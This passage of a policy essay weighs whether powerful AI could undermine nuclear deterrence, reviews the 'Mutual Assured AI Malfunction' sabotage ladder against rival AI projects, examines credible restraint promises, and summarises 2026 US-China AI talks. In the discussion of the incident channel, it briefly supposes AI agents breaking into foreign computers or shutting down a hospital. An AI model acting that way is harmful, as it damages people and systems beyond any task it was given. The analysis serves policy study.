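Most nuclear powers rely at least partly on submarines to survive a first strike. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. both warn that AI might expose the submarines or stop their missiles.

Patell and Guest (2026) consider this speculative in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper from two AI policy research groups. They point out that a state with such weapons would not be safe until it had reduced the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. In support, they cite Mitre and other analysts, including Coates, whose forthcoming paper concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough.

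A calculation with assumed numbers shows why the conditions are so demanding. Suppose that a country has eight missile submarines at sea, that its attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, and that the results are independent. The chance of sinking all eight is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

There is about a one in three chance that at least one submarine survives. If one surviving submarine launches 64 warheads and a missile defense stops 95 percent of them, about three will get through. Overall, the attacker has a 32 percent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. Raising the success rates of both the strike on the submarines and the missile defense to 99 percent cuts this to about 4 percent. The calculation leaves out bombers and land-based missiles.

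However, the assumption of independence favors the defender. A new way of finding one submarine would probably work on others of the same class, because they have the same hull and engines, so the attacker might find all eight. This is the best reason to take the warning about submarines seriously and to keep part of a deterrent on land or in the air.

Before striking, an attacker could also be more confident in its ability to track submarines than in its missile defense. It could practice following submarines in peacetime, for months if necessary, and learn how often it lost them, but it could not rehearse its missile defense against a full attack by the actual enemy. Its leader would have to rely on simulations and partial tests, and accept some risk of losing cities.

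A rival would also have more warning of a missile defense than of a better method of analyzing sonar data, which might leave no outward sign. Missile defense would require large numbers of interceptors or other equipment, and a rival that saw a country building them could add warheads or decoys in the meantime. The United States and the Soviet Union understood the danger of such a competition and limited their missile defenses by treaty in 1972.

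Neither side of this debate can point to a working system. Patell and Guest stress that states might act on their fears even if the weapons turned out to be impossible.

### Sabotaging the rival's AI

A defender that can't respond faster could try to slow the rival down. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will do this to any AI project that threatens to give one of them complete dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from the most threatening projects because it expected other states to disable those projects.

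They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the messages of an AI company's staff |
| Covert sabotage | Making a training run produce a disappointing model |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data center's power supply |
| Physical attack | Destroying data centers |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

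They argue that the owner could not prevent such attacks. Above-ground data centers have no defense against the fastest missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. They compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, a computer program designed to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment without being noticed.

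In the timing rule, sabotage lowers the rate at which new weapons arrive. If it cuts the rival's pace from one weapon every six months to one every 12 months, a defender with a six-month response time will have an average of 0.5 unanswered weapons instead of 1. But the rival may retaliate against the defender's data centers, leaving the two countries attacking each other. If the retaliation doubles the defender's response time to 12 months, the average goes back to 1.

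The main objection is the danger of escalation. Generous and colleagues write that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines, or whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. They fear that even a gap of several months between two countries' AI capabilities could lead to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs careful maintenance. They want governments to agree on what each step of the ladder means, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services.

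Covert sabotage also fits poorly with deterrence, because a threat has to be visible to deter anyone, and the milder attacks on the ladder work best when they are invisible. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which hides an attack. A victim that blames bad luck has not learned to fear sabotage, and one that suspects sabotage after every failure may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

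Sabotage would probably be less effective against weapons research than against the training of a new model. Once a rival has finished training a model, it can copy the model to many data centers and run it alongside ordinary commercial work. An attacker would then have to find the weapons research or destroy civilian computing on a large scale. Even destroying every data center would be too late if the research had already produced a working design.

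The historical examples in their paper are also ambiguous. The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States also let the Soviet Union end its nuclear monopoly in 1949. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks on AI projects are, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

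### Promises a rival can believe

Patell and Guest examine the problem from the leader's position. They assume that the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else and wants to persuade its adversaries not to attack first. It could do so by showing restraint, which means not threatening other countries' survival even if AI made that easy.

A country that has fallen behind can only ask the leader to show restraint and offer something in return, such as calling off its own sabotage.

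Patell and Guest give two reasons such a promise is hard to believe. The leading country's situation will change, so a penalty that seems large today may be trivial after AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Its intentions may also change, since elections bring in new people and great power may alter those already in office.

For example, suppose the leader would lose 10 units of reputation by breaking the promise, and domination would be worth 100 units to an aggressive government. Such a government could make the promise, wait until it had the weapons, and break it. Spending a lot of money now on a gesture of goodwill doesn't help either. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from not being attacked in the meantime, so it would pay for the same gesture.

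A deposit that the leader would lose by breaking its word is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked another country, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination, and a country with overwhelming weapons might take the chips back.

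One option is to make aggression physically difficult, for instance with weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Another is to build AI systems that either can't design decisive weapons or will refuse to. But nobody knows how to make AI models refuse reliably. Even if models did refuse, general research could still produce discoveries with military uses, as it has in the past.

Adversaries would have to verify that the AI systems they know about have these limits, and that there are no others they don't know about. Patell and Guest consider both difficult. Ruling out unknown systems might require adversaries to track large amounts of computing power throughout the United States, in case there is a secret data center.

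Some of their more modest proposals concern military secrecy. The United States develops its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs, and only a handful of people in Congress receive reports on some of these. The government could rule out such limited reporting for weapons that come from AI research. But they admit that announcing this rule might suggest that new weapons were on the way and frighten the countries it was supposed to reassure.

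They are more optimistic about a world in which nobody is sure what AI can do. An adversary considering a preventive attack would then have to multiply several uncertain judgments. Suppose that it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive weapon is possible, a 40 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it to destroy other countries' independence. Its overall fear is:

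0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

If several partial measures together halved the last figure, the total would fall to 5 percent. That might be enough to prevent a war, even though none of the measures offered a guarantee.

Restraint in this sense rules out only threats to a country's survival. The leader could keep its promise and still surprise a rival with a new weapon in a limited war over an island or a shipping route.

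### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not gone nearly so far. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because President Trump dislikes the usual term. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical Chinese statement that uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

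Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel might cover an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

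In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans that went slightly further. He expected the US and China to share their practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

They were also still trying to outdo each other. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. That week, the US Commerce Department published rules restricting China's remote use of advanced chips in data centers abroad, and Beijing warned of countermeasures. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes the rules as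 an attempt to stop China from training the most advanced AI models.

Such rules are a peaceful way to slow a rival's inventions, with less risk of war than sabotage. But they may make it harder to set up the deposit that Patell and Guest propose, because a country that has just lost access to chips abroad has a good reason to keep its next ones at home.

The incident channel would be most useful for telling accidents from attacks. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company by mistake, Beijing could say so within hours, before Washington decided how to respond. Washington would still have to judge whether to believe it. Neither government has any reason to use the channel to warn the other about a weapon it is developing in secret.
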